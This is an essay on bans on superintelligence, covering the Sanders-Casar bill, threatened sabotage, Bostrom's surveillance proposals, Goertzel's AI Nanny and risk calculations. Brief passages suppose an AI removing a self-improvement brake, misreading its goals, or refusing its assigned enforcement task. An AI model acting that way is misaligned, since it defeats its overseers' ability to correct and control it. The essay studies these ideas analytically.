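A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would look for breaches. Companies would submit plans before starting development and get approval before releasing a model. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the department could inspect powerful models and order companies to disconnect dangerous ones from the internet, change them or make them inoperative. This is stronger than a rule that applies only at release, but it still depends on companies describing their training runs honestly and on officials being able to recognise a dangerous plan.

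The department would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. But if superintelligence is dangerous because people could not control it, officials could not count on being able to destroy it. There would be less reason for a permanent ban if they could reliably do so.

Under the Sanders-Casar bill, people who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from the industry for ten years. A company could lose its permission to operate, and the government could seize assets and intellectual property connected with the violation. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, compares the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Such penalties would probably deter American executives, who have much to lose, but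 they would do little to deter a foreign government or someone who expected superintelligence to put them beyond the reach of the courts.

The pause would end when the department was fully staffed and had written the required safety rules. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune the systems covered by the pause, or deploy any that they had not already released. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office found that writing federal rules had taken about four years on average in the sixteen cases it examined. A president who disliked the pause would prolong it by leaving the department unstaffed, but could shorten it by appointing people who wrote weak rules quickly. The head of the department would also adjust the 10²⁵ threshold every year. If the threshold rose while training methods improved, that would be a clear sign that the law was failing.

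The bill would bind companies under American jurisdiction and instruct the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence. Without such agreements, it would achieve much less. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too, but the pause wasn't enforced elsewhere, the next country might catch up in only a couple of years. Both estimates are for reaching the current frontier, and developing superintelligence from there could take longer.

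### Whether Congress is likely to pass it

The bill has stayed in committee since September, with the Senate version before the Commerce Committee and the House version before the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. On 2 December Sanders called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech, but no vote followed. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) points out that only the president can formally declare a national emergency.

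Bills expire when a Congress ends, so Sanders has to reintroduce his in January 2027. He will be in a better position then, because Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections and will decide which bills come to a vote and whom committees call to testify. Sanders is due to lead the Senate's health, education and labour committee, where he can hold hearings, although his bill went to a different committee. *Sen. Bernie Sanders will declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) reports that Michigan's newly elected senator, Abdul El-Sayed, has backed similar proposals. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants the pause and the ban on the Democratic agenda from the first day.

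Even if a majority supports the bill, opponents in the Senate can usually delay it indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. President Trump could then veto it, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. He is likely to oppose the bill, since at the United Nations in September he rejected what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and his Executive Order 14409 rules out compulsory licences before companies release new models. A president who takes office in January 2029 might think differently, but by then the bill's definitions may no longer fit the newest models.

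Supporters also cite public opinion. Giella (2026), in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*, refers to a Politico poll in which about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. She also reports that voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, puts the count at about 33 of roughly 45, and explains that the voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. Either count shows that data centres are unpopular, but not that the same voters would support prison terms for AI developers.

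### Threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a way to prevent a dangerous project without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was running the data company Scale AI at the time. They thought a moratorium would fail because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

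Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed that rival powers deter each other by threatening sabotage. They called this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return. If one country seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals could spy on the project, corrupt its training runs through cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A country that expected this would have less reason to start such a project. They regarded accelerating, automated AI research as one of the clearest reasons to intervene, so they were trying to deter something close to Good's intelligence explosion.

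The proposal does not need rivals to trust each other or agree on a legal definition, and it can restrain governments that would never sign a treaty. Its weakest part is detection. In the Cold War, each side could see a missile launch within minutes and had little doubt about what it meant, but a rapid improvement in algorithms might leave no visible sign outside the company that made it.

Suppose an intelligence agency watches 100 large data centres, one of which is running a dangerous project. The agency recognises a dangerous project 90% of the time and suspects an ordinary data centre 5% of the time. On average it will suspect about five ordinary sites, so any particular suspect has only about a 15% chance of being the dangerous one. An attack on a suspected site would probably hit a company doing legitimate work and might start a war. If the agency waited for better evidence, the project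 might finish first.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, who work on AI policy, argued in 2025 that mutual sabotage probably would not work. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation also questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. Nuclear deterrence threatens devastating retaliation for an attack, whereas sabotage has to stop a project before it succeeds. A cyberattack may only delay the project, and its owner can move the work to a hidden or better protected site. The threat of sabotage could therefore encourage secrecy, which makes projects harder to detect.

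Rivals would also have to maintain the threat indefinitely. It works only while they can find dangerous projects and are willing to attack them, and they would have to prove both again whenever AI became easier to hide. The threat may be more useful for enforcing a treaty than for replacing one. A treaty could define the forbidden activity and give inspectors access, so governments would be less likely to attack the wrong site.

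### The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which tens of thousands of people signed. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence that would end only when most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports building it.

The Statement does not fully answer Yudkowsky's challenge, because it does not define superintelligence, set a penalty for breaches or explain how anyone would detect them. Its purpose is political, and leaving out these details probably made it easier for people with very different views to sign. It may still make an enforceable law more likely, but the number of signatures does not show how many people would accept the treaty's limits on chips and research.

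The most specific part is how the prohibition would end, but it leaves open how many scientists make a consensus and which scientists to count. Scientists are currently far from agreement. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

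Critics can reasonably ask how scientists would ever agree that superintelligence is safe if nobody may build it. Scientists could learn much from weaker systems, and engineers often show that a design is safe before building it at full size. But if the hardest problems appear only in systems that people can no longer control, evidence from weaker systems may never settle the question. The requirement for scientific agreement could then keep the ban in place indefinitely, although the signatories asked for a prohibition that could end.

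### The case against a ban

Trump's main argument is that the United States must keep its lead over China. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," he said in September 2026. Casar told reporters that some people, including some in the technology industry, had objected to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. Competition is a strong objection to a pause by one country. It applies less to the treaty, which is meant to restrain both countries, though each government would have to believe its inspectors could catch the other cheating.

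If Scher and colleagues were right about the six-month lead, it also complicates the argument from competition. The leading country would soon lose its lead if it paused alone, but it would have little time to use that lead for safety work if it continued. Whether it should pause or race therefore depends on whether a rival would agree to stop.

During President Xi's visit to Washington that month, Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi, including a ban on superintelligence. Axios reported that the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on superintelligence, and the American side also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents. These contacts could lead to inspections, but neither limits training. A shared list of large data centres or an exchange of inspectors would be better evidence that a treaty was becoming possible.

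Opponents also object that people would lose the benefits of more advanced AI. Casar replied that his bill would not pause every AI system, and that he looked forward to medical breakthroughs. Specialised systems could produce some of these, but Scher and colleagues accept that their treaty would mean giving up some useful capabilities. Some patients might therefore miss a cure that a more general system would have found.

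Defining which systems to ban is also difficult. TechRadar notes that computers have surpassed people at particular tasks for decades, so regulators would have to decide when a system had improved at too many of them. Suppose they tested AI on 100 kinds of work and banned any system that beat experts at more than 80. A company could deliberately leave ten of the tasks out of training and sell a system that beat experts at 80, even if it could quickly learn the rest. The sponsors tried to prevent this by also covering systems that people could easily modify to pass the limit, but then regulators would have to judge what a system might become as well as what it can do now.

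Some people who worry about superintelligence also think a ban goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for pressing Congress to act but wanted a "more measured approach". He has called elsewhere for a verifiable agreement between Trump and Xi. Such disagreements are mainly about which measure would work, and evidence about inspections could help resolve them.

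### When the bans would end

Only the American prohibition on superintelligence is written to be permanent. The table shows how each measure could end, either as planned or sooner.

| Proposal | Planned end | How it could end sooner |
|---|---|---|
| US–China treaty | When governments judge that superintelligence can be developed safely | A leading power withdraws or cheats |
| US pause on advanced AI | When the new department is staffed and has written its rules | Congress repeals it, or officials write weak rules quickly |
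| US ban on superintelligence | None | Congress repeals it |
| Threatened sabotage | None | Rivals can no longer find or stop dangerous projects |
| 2025 Statement | When scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it | A government decides too early that both conditions are met |

A law with no end date remains in force until a legislature changes it. If each two-year Congress had a 5% chance of repealing the ban, the ban would have about a 60% chance of lasting twenty years and a 28% chance of lasting fifty. Pressure to repeal it might grow if a rival country continued its research, or if AI built before the ban brought large benefits and no disaster.

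Stronger legal forms do not remove this problem. The United States wrote its ban on alcohol into the Constitution, which is much harder to change than ordinary law, but the ban took effect in January 1920 and was repealed in December 1933. The United States also left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, thirty years after signing it, by giving six months' notice. In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel brought forward a bill on superintelligence in September 2026, but no Parliament can bind a later one, so a later Parliament could repeal even a law meant to be permanent.

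Even some supporters of the American bill have in mind something shorter than a permanent ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", according to the Associated Press. A permanent ban would have to stop later voters and governments from repealing it.

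## Counting the cost of making a ban permanent

A ban on superintelligence could last indefinitely only if its yearly failure rate kept falling towards zero, so something would have to keep strengthening it long after the people who adopted it had died. The main candidates are a world order that can watch and stop everyone, an AI that prevents people from building stronger AI, and a lasting agreement with no central power behind it. A more reliable enforcer could also do more harm.

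### A world order able to stop everyone

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey balls are technologies that do both good and harm. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back because they cannot un-invent a technology. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided black balls so far through luck rather than special care.

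Bostrom's main example concerns nuclear weapons. Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. He imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had instead found a way to make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government could close every physics department, but some of the excluded physicists would work out why it had done so, and scientists abroad would discover the method. No one could confiscate all the glass and metal either. Among billions of people, a few would then destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom or just to see what happened.

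Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so much that some would destroy civilisation even if doing so greatly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, which is a lower bar than existential catastrophe. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

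He distinguishes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and people use it in the belief that it is safe | A physics experiment unexpectedly destroys the planet |
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | A bomb made of glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain by doing something enormously destructive | A nuclear power can strike first without suffering retaliation |
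| 2b | Many people gain by doing something slightly harmful | Global warming several times worse than the real one |

Bostrom mentions a race to superintelligence as a real case in which powerful actors have an incentive to endanger everyone. The leading developer might have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone who takes greater risks. If computers became powerful enough for a lone hacker to build a dangerous system, as Yudkowsky expected, AI would resemble the easily made bomb. The remedy would then change from restraining governments and large companies, which requires some power above them, to watching individuals.

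Stopping all technological development would avoid every black ball, but Bostrom considers this unrealistic. He also thinks it would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. He concludes that a general defence would need both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance.

He illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI systems analyse the recordings in real time, and officers review anything suspicious and can send police or a drone. He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of world output. He expects that in the world where bombs are easy to make, the public would strongly support locking up a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter after attackers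 had ruined a few great cities.

Surveillance of citizens would not restrain their governments, and Bostrom warns that stronger domestic control might even make wars between states worse. Restraining governments would require global governance, either by a powerful international institution or by one superpower dominant enough to impose its decisions on everyone else. Either could become a *singleton*, a single decision-making power at the highest level in the world that can prevent any challenge to itself.

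A singleton could lower a ban's failure rate in ways that a treaty cannot. No country could withdraw, inspectors could go anywhere, and the authorities could repair the weakness that each attempted breach exposed. But the ban would then depend on the authorities. They would control the world's chips, they would be tempted to build superintelligence by the same advantages that tempt companies and governments today, and nobody could stop them.

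### An AI that prevents stronger AI

An AI might enforce a ban more dependably than any government, since it would not grow old or face elections. In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a system about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, which he thought might be possible within a couple of decades. It would have access to worldwide surveillance and command a large force of robots. Its goals would include ending disease and scarcity and preventing any technology that threatened its ability to do its job. It would also have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly raising its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose.

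Goertzel wanted the AI Nanny to be temporary. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a period he admitted was arbitrary, and people would use the time to learn how to build that AI well. If they had not succeeded by then, they could launch the Nanny again. One premise of his argument is that a permanent or very long restriction on new technology is undesirable. His later paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a Nanny that would prevent an intelligence explosion forever.

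A system as far above people as people are above apes would already be a superintelligence. To build one, developers would have to bring an AI up to that level and make it stop there, which would be controlling a take-off rather than preventing one. If they could do this safely, they would have solved much of the problem that made a ban seem necessary, but if not, the Nanny itself might cause the catastrophe.

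Goertzel argued that holding an AI at a fixed level is much easier than building one that keeps its goals while it improves itself without limit. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, two researchers at Yudkowsky's institute, disagreed. They thought, according to the encyclopedia entry *Nanny AI*, that a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a superintelligence that acts for people's benefit. Goertzel is probably right that a fixed level makes the task easier, but the Nanny would still have to interpret its goals correctly while being cleverer than its supervisors and controlling more force. Goertzel included a goal of listening to people who thought it had misunderstood its instructions, and conceded that it might misunderstand that goal too. He also imagined someone finding a fatal flaw in the plan just after launch, when nobody could undo it, and offered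 no remedy.

An enforcer that must stay limited needs a brake. Yudkowsky described a simple one in 2001, a counter that records every improvement an AI makes to itself. If the AI normally makes 1,000 improvements a day, it stops improving itself once it has made 50,000 that its programmers have not approved, and it shuts down at 51,000. Yudkowsky recommended this for any self-improving system, but warned that it would miss an explosion caused by a few very large improvements. A more advanced AI might also notice the brake and remove it unless it agreed with the reasons for it. A counter could help during development, but we could not rely on it to restrain a powerful Nanny for centuries.

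Yudkowsky's own idea of an enforcer, the *Sysop*, was a superintelligence that would act as a kind of operating system for the Solar System. People could do as they liked with the matter they owned, but the Sysop would block any attempt to attack or torture someone else. He expected a situation with many independent superintelligences to be unstable, because one of them would eventually turn out to be an aggressor.

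The Sysop would exist only after an intelligence explosion, so it could at most prevent later ones. Yudkowsky suggested that a benevolent AI would probably decide to create it, and thought programmers should leave that decision to the AI. He also thought a benevolent AI would agree to delay its own take-off while its programmers caught up, but that a permanent delay was "probably impossible to justify" to any AI with sound goals. If he is right, a benevolent AI built to enforce a permanent ban might refuse to do so.

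### Agreement without a central power

The third possibility is that people continue to agree. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes that governments forbid systems that combine high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence until humanity deliberately decides otherwise. He would not permanently limit research or AI in general, and he would still allow what he calls Tool AI, such as a program that is far better than any chemist at designing medicines but can do little else.

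In his essay, Aguirre also argues against building an enforcer. In *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, he describes four ways a race to AGI could end: the competitors might stop by agreement or under outside pressure, one might win and stop the others, they might destroy each other's ability to continue, or several might go on until they reach superintelligence. A project to build an AI Nanny would be an attempt to win and stop the others. Aguirre argues that no existing institution could house such a project without inviting immediate attack, because rivals would conclude that the AI was either out of control, and so a danger to everyone, or under control, and so a danger to them.

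Aguirre would start with closer oversight and stricter liability. Developers would have to measure and report the compute they use. Companies that combined autonomy, generality and superior intelligence in one system would be strictly liable for any harm it caused, while makers of safer tools would have some legal protection. Governments would also set hard limits on the compute used to train AI and to run it, and manufacturers would build these limits into AI chips, much as phone makers build in security features. Containing AI in the longer term would also require international agreements.

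These measures might make a ban stronger over time. Companies that earned good profits from permitted tools would lose less by obeying. Investors would avoid projects with unlimited liability, and fewer researchers would learn how to build the forbidden systems. People who grew up with the ban might come to see superintelligence as something decent people do not build. However, norms can also weaken. The taboo on solar geoengineering research faded soon after one respected scientist challenged it.

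Bostrom explains why changing people's motives may achieve little once a technology is widely available. Suppose the number of malicious people needed to devastate civilisation is equally likely to lie anywhere between one and 10,000 on a logarithmic scale, so that each tenfold range has the same probability. Halving the number of malicious people then lowers the chance that there are enough of them by only about 7.5 percentage points, because a factor of two is about 0.3 of a tenfold step and the range spans four such steps. Bostrom himself estimates a reduction of 5 or 10%. Motives matter more when only a few states can act, because a change of attitude in two or three governments could remove most of the danger.

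A norm against superintelligence therefore protects people most while training a dangerous system takes a huge data centre, and would protect them much less if a small group could do it. Aguirre accepts that people may eventually choose to exceed his limit once they have the scientific understanding and the institutions to build more powerful systems safely. His proposal makes tyranny less likely than a singleton would, but it leaves every later generation free to lift the limit.

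### The risk of permanent tyranny

A tyranny that could never end would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argued that the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century failed to last because of weaknesses that technology and politics might remove. Nazi Germany lost a war against outside powers. The Soviet Union and China became less extreme after Stalin and Mao died, because their successors were less committed to the system. Citizens and officials could also see that freer countries were richer.

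A world government would have no outside enemies and no richer neighbours for its citizens to envy. Better surveillance could expose dissent earlier, and longer lives could delay changes of leader. Caplan put the chance that a totalitarian world government would arise within the next thousand years and last at least a thousand years at 5%. He lowered his estimate to 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25% if that number fell to one. These are personal guesses, but the 250-fold difference reflects how much he thought separate countries protect people, a protection that a singleton would remove.

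Advanced AI might make such a government last far longer. *AGI and Lock-In* (Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, 2022) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve an institution's goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. Computers can detect and correct errors in stored information, so an institution could keep an exact record of its goals in many places. AI systems could apply those goals to new situations, check each other, and replace any copy whose goals had changed. With AI police and soldiers, rulers would no longer depend on people who might refuse an order. This kind of lock-in could preserve good institutions as well as bad ones, but people would find it very hard to correct a mistake in either.

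Without AGI, the enforcers of a permanent ban would be ordinary people who die, quarrel and lose interest, so neither the ban nor any tyranny it led to would be likely to last forever. AGI might make enforcement practically permanent, but someone would then have built much of what the ban forbids, and any resulting tyranny might be permanent too.

An estimate of a ban's total risk has to include the chance that enforcing it leads to permanent tyranny. Suppose a loosely enforced ban has a 60% chance of eventually failing, a strictly enforced one has a 10% chance, and one failure in five leads to an existential catastrophe. If we ignore tyranny, strict enforcement reduces the risk from 12% to 2%. If strict enforcement also brings a 5% chance of permanent tyranny, the total is about 7%, still below 12%. If that chance is 25%, Caplan's figure for a world with one government, the total is about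 27%. On these assumptions, strict enforcement reduces the overall risk only if its chance of causing permanent tyranny is below 10%.

Caplan's figures need two corrections before they can be used in this calculation. A totalitarian government that fell after a thousand years would be horrific but not permanent. Tyranny is also possible without a ban, since a company or government that controlled superintelligence might use it to rule everyone, so the calculation should include only the risk that enforcement adds. Both corrections make strict enforcement look better than it does at 27%, but neither reduces its risk to zero.

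Bostrom acknowledges these dangers, writing that if a harmful ideology or interest group captured a world government, it could be "game over for political progress". He does not judge whether the protection is worth the danger, and presents his argument as one consideration in favour of surveillance and global governance, to weigh against others that he leaves aside. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the EA Forum, defends him on similar grounds, pointing out that he calls mass surveillance necessary only for particular black balls, such as an engineered disease with which one person could kill billions.

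Bostrom argues that waiting for clear evidence of a black ball could be a mistake, because surveillance on this scale takes years to build and the warning might come only days or hours in advance. Governments could build the system early and leave most of it switched off, but he admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", ready for anyone who gained control of it. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve each use. He also thinks that a system built carefully in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny if it replaced a cruder one that frightened governments would otherwise build in a crisis. Independent bodies would protect against misuse as long as no single power could appoint, threaten or abolish them all, which is hard to guarantee in a world with a singleton.

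### How far enforcement would have to reach

Supporters of a ban can reply that enforcing it would not require anything like a Panopticon. Aguirre points out that only a handful of companies make specialised AI chips, so governments could enforce the limits through them. The US–China treaty described earlier would monitor sites with the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips, and a few tens of thousands of researchers at most. This would be intrusive for those researchers, but not for the more than eight billion other people. Bostrom's own analysis supports this reply, since he accepts that controlling materials and equipment works well against some threats. AI today is much more like the real atomic bomb, which needs rare materials, than his hypothetical one made of glass and metal.

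The reply is strong for the near future but may weaken later. An H100 running at half its peak speed for a year performs about 1.6 × 10²² operations. If a dangerous system takes 10²⁷ operations with today's methods, as in an earlier example, a single chip could train one in a year once the requirement had fallen about 63,000-fold. That would take about ten years if methods became three times as efficient every year, or about sixty if a ban slowed the improvement to 1.2 times a year. Inspectors might have more time than this because one chip might not have enough memory for such a system, but faster chips would reduce that time.

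Governments could respond to better chips and algorithms by restricting smaller groups of chips, then individual chips, and eventually ordinary computers. They could also stop progress in chips and algorithms, but they would then have to supervise far more factories and scientists. The smallest group of chips that inspectors need to track is therefore a useful measure of how burdensome the ban is. If that group shrinks from sixteen chips to four and then to one, enforcement is moving towards the surveillance that the ban's supporters said would be unnecessary. Another bad sign would be an enforcement agency that exempts itself from the limits and trains its own powerful systems.

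Governments could guard against abuse by making the inspectors' powers expire unless legislatures renewed them every ten years. Each renewal vote would give citizens a chance to dismiss an enforcer that had become oppressive, but also a chance to end the ban.

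## Comparing the risk of going ahead with the risk of a failed ban

Unless a ban is guaranteed to last, it carries the risk that someone will break it and build AI with less care than the people who obeyed it would have taken. A ban is the safer choice only if its total risk, including the risk of failure, is lower than the risk of developing AI openly with the best available care. Yudkowsky made this comparison in 2001 and decided against a ban. By 2023 he was calling for one, mainly because he had changed his mind about the risks on each side.

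### Yudkowsky's example

Yudkowsky thought that many people were not used to thinking about existential risks, so they could choose badly. Someone who finds all such risks equally unacceptable has no reason to ask which is larger. They may prefer a 95% chance of facing a 90% risk, with an "alleged" 5% chance of facing none, to facing a 20% risk for certain.

The total risk of the gamble is 0.95 × 90%, or 85.5%, more than four times the 20% it was supposed to avoid. Yudkowsky chose these figures to illustrate a mistake, not as estimates. He wrote "alleged" because wishful thinking can make a hopeless plan look like a real chance. He also thought frightened people run directly away from a threat when a ten-degree change of course would be safer.

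### The break-even rule

Let *g* be the existential risk of going ahead with the best available care, *f* the risk if people try a ban and it breaks down, and *q* the chance that the ban holds for good. If a ban that holds carries no risk, the total risk of trying one is (1 − *q*) × *f*. This is lower than *g* when

*q* > 1 − *g*/*f*

If *g* is 20% and *f* is 90%, *q* has to exceed 1 − 20/90, or about 78%, for the ban to be the better choice. If *f* equals *g*, any chance of success makes the ban better. If a failed ban still provides useful time, so that *f* is below *g*, the ban is better even if it is certain to fail.

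A ban with a small chance of holding can therefore be worth trying. A ban with a 5% chance of success is safer than going ahead at a 20% risk as long as *f* is below about 21%. When *q* is this small, the comparison depends almost entirely on whether a failed ban leaves the world more dangerous than no ban.

The yearly failure rates estimated earlier give values for *q*. A ban whose failure rate starts at 1% a year and halves every decade has about an 87% chance of lasting for ever. If *f* is 90%, its total risk is about 12%, which is lower than 20%. A ban that starts at 5% a year and halves every decade has a 49% chance of lasting, and with the same *f* its total risk is about 46%. If the failure rate never falls, *q* is zero, and the ban reduces existential risk only if *f* is below *g*.

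A successful ban has risks too, since its enforcers might become tyrants or another technology might cause a catastrophe while it is in force. If *s* is the existential risk when the ban holds, and *s* is lower than *f*, the ban is safer than going ahead when

*q* > (*f* − *g*)/(*f* − *s*)

The table shows how likely the ban has to be to hold.

| Risk of going ahead (*g*) | Risk after a failed ban (*f*) | Needed if *s* is 0 | Needed if *s* is 5% | Needed if *s* is 10% |
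|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 90% | 78% | 82% | 88% |
| 20% | 40% | 50% | 57% | 67% |
| 20% | 25% | 20% | 25% | 33% |
| 20% | 20% | Any chance | Any chance | Any chance |
| 20% | 15% | Better even if it fails | Better even if it fails | Better even if it fails |
| 95% | 99% | 4% | 4% | 4% |

If *s* reached 20% in the first row, even a ban that was certain to hold would be no safer than going ahead. The risks of enforcement matter much less in the bottom row, where going ahead would almost certainly lead to catastrophe.

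### What happens after a ban fails

In 2001, Yudkowsky had several reasons to expect *f* to be much larger than *g*. He assumed that the most advanced projects would have the best researchers, who were also the most likely to understand how to make an AI safe. If governments outlawed AI research, the leading project would be more likely to belong to a fringe group or a rogue state that cared less about safety. It would also work out of public view, and safety researchers would find it harder to share what they had learned.

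Yudkowsky expected growing computing power to make this worse. With enough of it, developers could build an AI by directed evolution, generating many variants of a program and keeping the best, without understanding the result. Making such an AI safe would take so much extra work that a project that skipped it would finish first. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects under these conditions, but not a hundred. If each project independently had a 5% chance of neglecting safety, the chance that none did would be 60% with ten projects and 0.6% with a hundred.

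A recent forum post, *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, raises similar concerns about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, call for a worldwide ban. The ban might let an underground laboratory win the race. Companies that expected the ban might speed up to finish before it took effect. The book's proposed ban on publishing AI research might also slow work on safety and keep its results from the laboratory that most needed them.

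A commenter replied that a well-designed ban would leave a secret project with fewer resources. The commenter also argued that if companies were going to do something reckless, they should do it early, while their systems were weaker, and that safety research could continue in secret, as much military science does. This last argument is the weakest, because secret results would reach approved researchers but not an illegal laboratory. The commenter conceded that a bad ban might make an underground project more likely to win, even if it made such projects rarer.

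They disagree mainly about how hard superintelligence is to build. The post's author thinks it is fairly easy, so a small hidden team might succeed after the large companies stop. The commenter expects that, for now, it would take enormous resources, which inspectors could find.

Policy can change *f* substantially. Suppose a leading company would otherwise build superintelligence at a 40% risk (*g*). If a ban fails, a secret laboratory might finish first, at an 80% risk, or governments might discover the breach and start a joint project, at a risk of only 30% because safety research had continued during the ban. If these outcomes are equally likely, *f* is 55%, and the ban needs about a 27% chance of holding to be no riskier than going ahead. If better intelligence work cuts the secret laboratory's chance of finishing first to 20%, *f* falls to 40%, equal to *g*, and any chance of holding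 makes the ban less risky.

Treating *f* as fixed is therefore a mistake, because governments can influence it by funding safety research during the ban and agreeing in advance what to do if the ban breaks down. As part of that plan, they have to decide whether to assume that a secret project exists and race against it. According to the commenter, Yudkowsky's institute would not race, while some other people who favour a ban would. Racing might beat a careless project, but it would destroy the ban for nothing if no secret project existed.

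### How Yudkowsky came to support a halt

In 2001 Yudkowsky believed that a careful developer had a good chance of success, but he later lost that confidence. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he observed that AI researchers take the possibility of losing to a rival very seriously, but that the possibility of killing everyone by their own mistake seems less real to them. By 2022 he was calling survival unattainable.

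The following year he published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* in TIME magazine. He wrote that everyone would die if development continued, and called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Under his proposal, governments would lower the limit on compute as algorithms improved and be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by airstrike.

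The book explains why he no longer expects careful development to help much. According to Lawfare's summary, training may select for competent, helpful and honest systems but still produce minds with strange goals that lead to dangerous behaviour in new situations. If nobody knows how to prevent this, a careful developer is hardly safer than a careless one, and *g* is nearly as high as *f*.

Suppose *g* is 99% and *f* is 99.5%. A ban lowers the risk if it has more than about a 0.5% chance of holding. Even the 5% chance in the 2001 example would be worth taking, because it would lower the risk from 99% to about 94.5%. Yudkowsky could therefore support a ban without thinking it likely. In TIME he wrote that if governments adopted such a policy, he and his partner would tell each other that a miracle had happened.

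He also became more optimistic about enforcement, at least for the near future. The book's online supplement, in *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, agrees with Aguirre that a ban would not be particularly invasive today because specialised chips are needed. Yudkowsky's old worry about the lone hacker remains in another part of the supplement, *Why a research ban?*, which warns that a ban would fail sooner if ordinary consumer hardware became powerful enough.

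Yudkowsky also changed how he used nuclear weapons as a comparison. In 2001 he challenged supporters of relinquishment to abolish nuclear weapons first. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he cites the agreements to limit their spread as evidence that the United States and the Soviet Union could cooperate despite hating each other. He still says that a ban on superintelligence has to work everywhere, because shutting down 5% of AI research would only slightly delay everyone's death.

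His view of delay changed too. In 2001 he had argued that postponing safety research would not make the problem easier. In TIME he wrote that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long as the sixty-odd years it had taken researchers to reach the AI of 2023. If so, a ban of thirty years or more would give people time to do that work.

He still thinks a ban could not last forever. In *Can a monitoring regime last forever?*, he and Soares argue that researchers would probably find much more efficient methods or somebody would get round the ban. They also think a permanent halt would be a poor choice. They want to use a temporary halt to make people far more intelligent through biotechnology, so that later researchers could build superintelligence safely at the first attempt.

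In the rule, *q* is then the chance that the ban lasts until such researchers exist, and *s* includes the risk of their attempt. If *g* is 95%, *f* is 99% and *s* is 30%, the ban needs only about a 6% chance of lasting that long to be worthwhile. If *g* is 20%, *f* is 40% and *s* is still 30%, no ban would be worthwhile. To favor a ban, someone with those estimates would need reasons to think that a later attempt would be much safer, or that a failed ban would do little harm.

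### When the size of the risk matters

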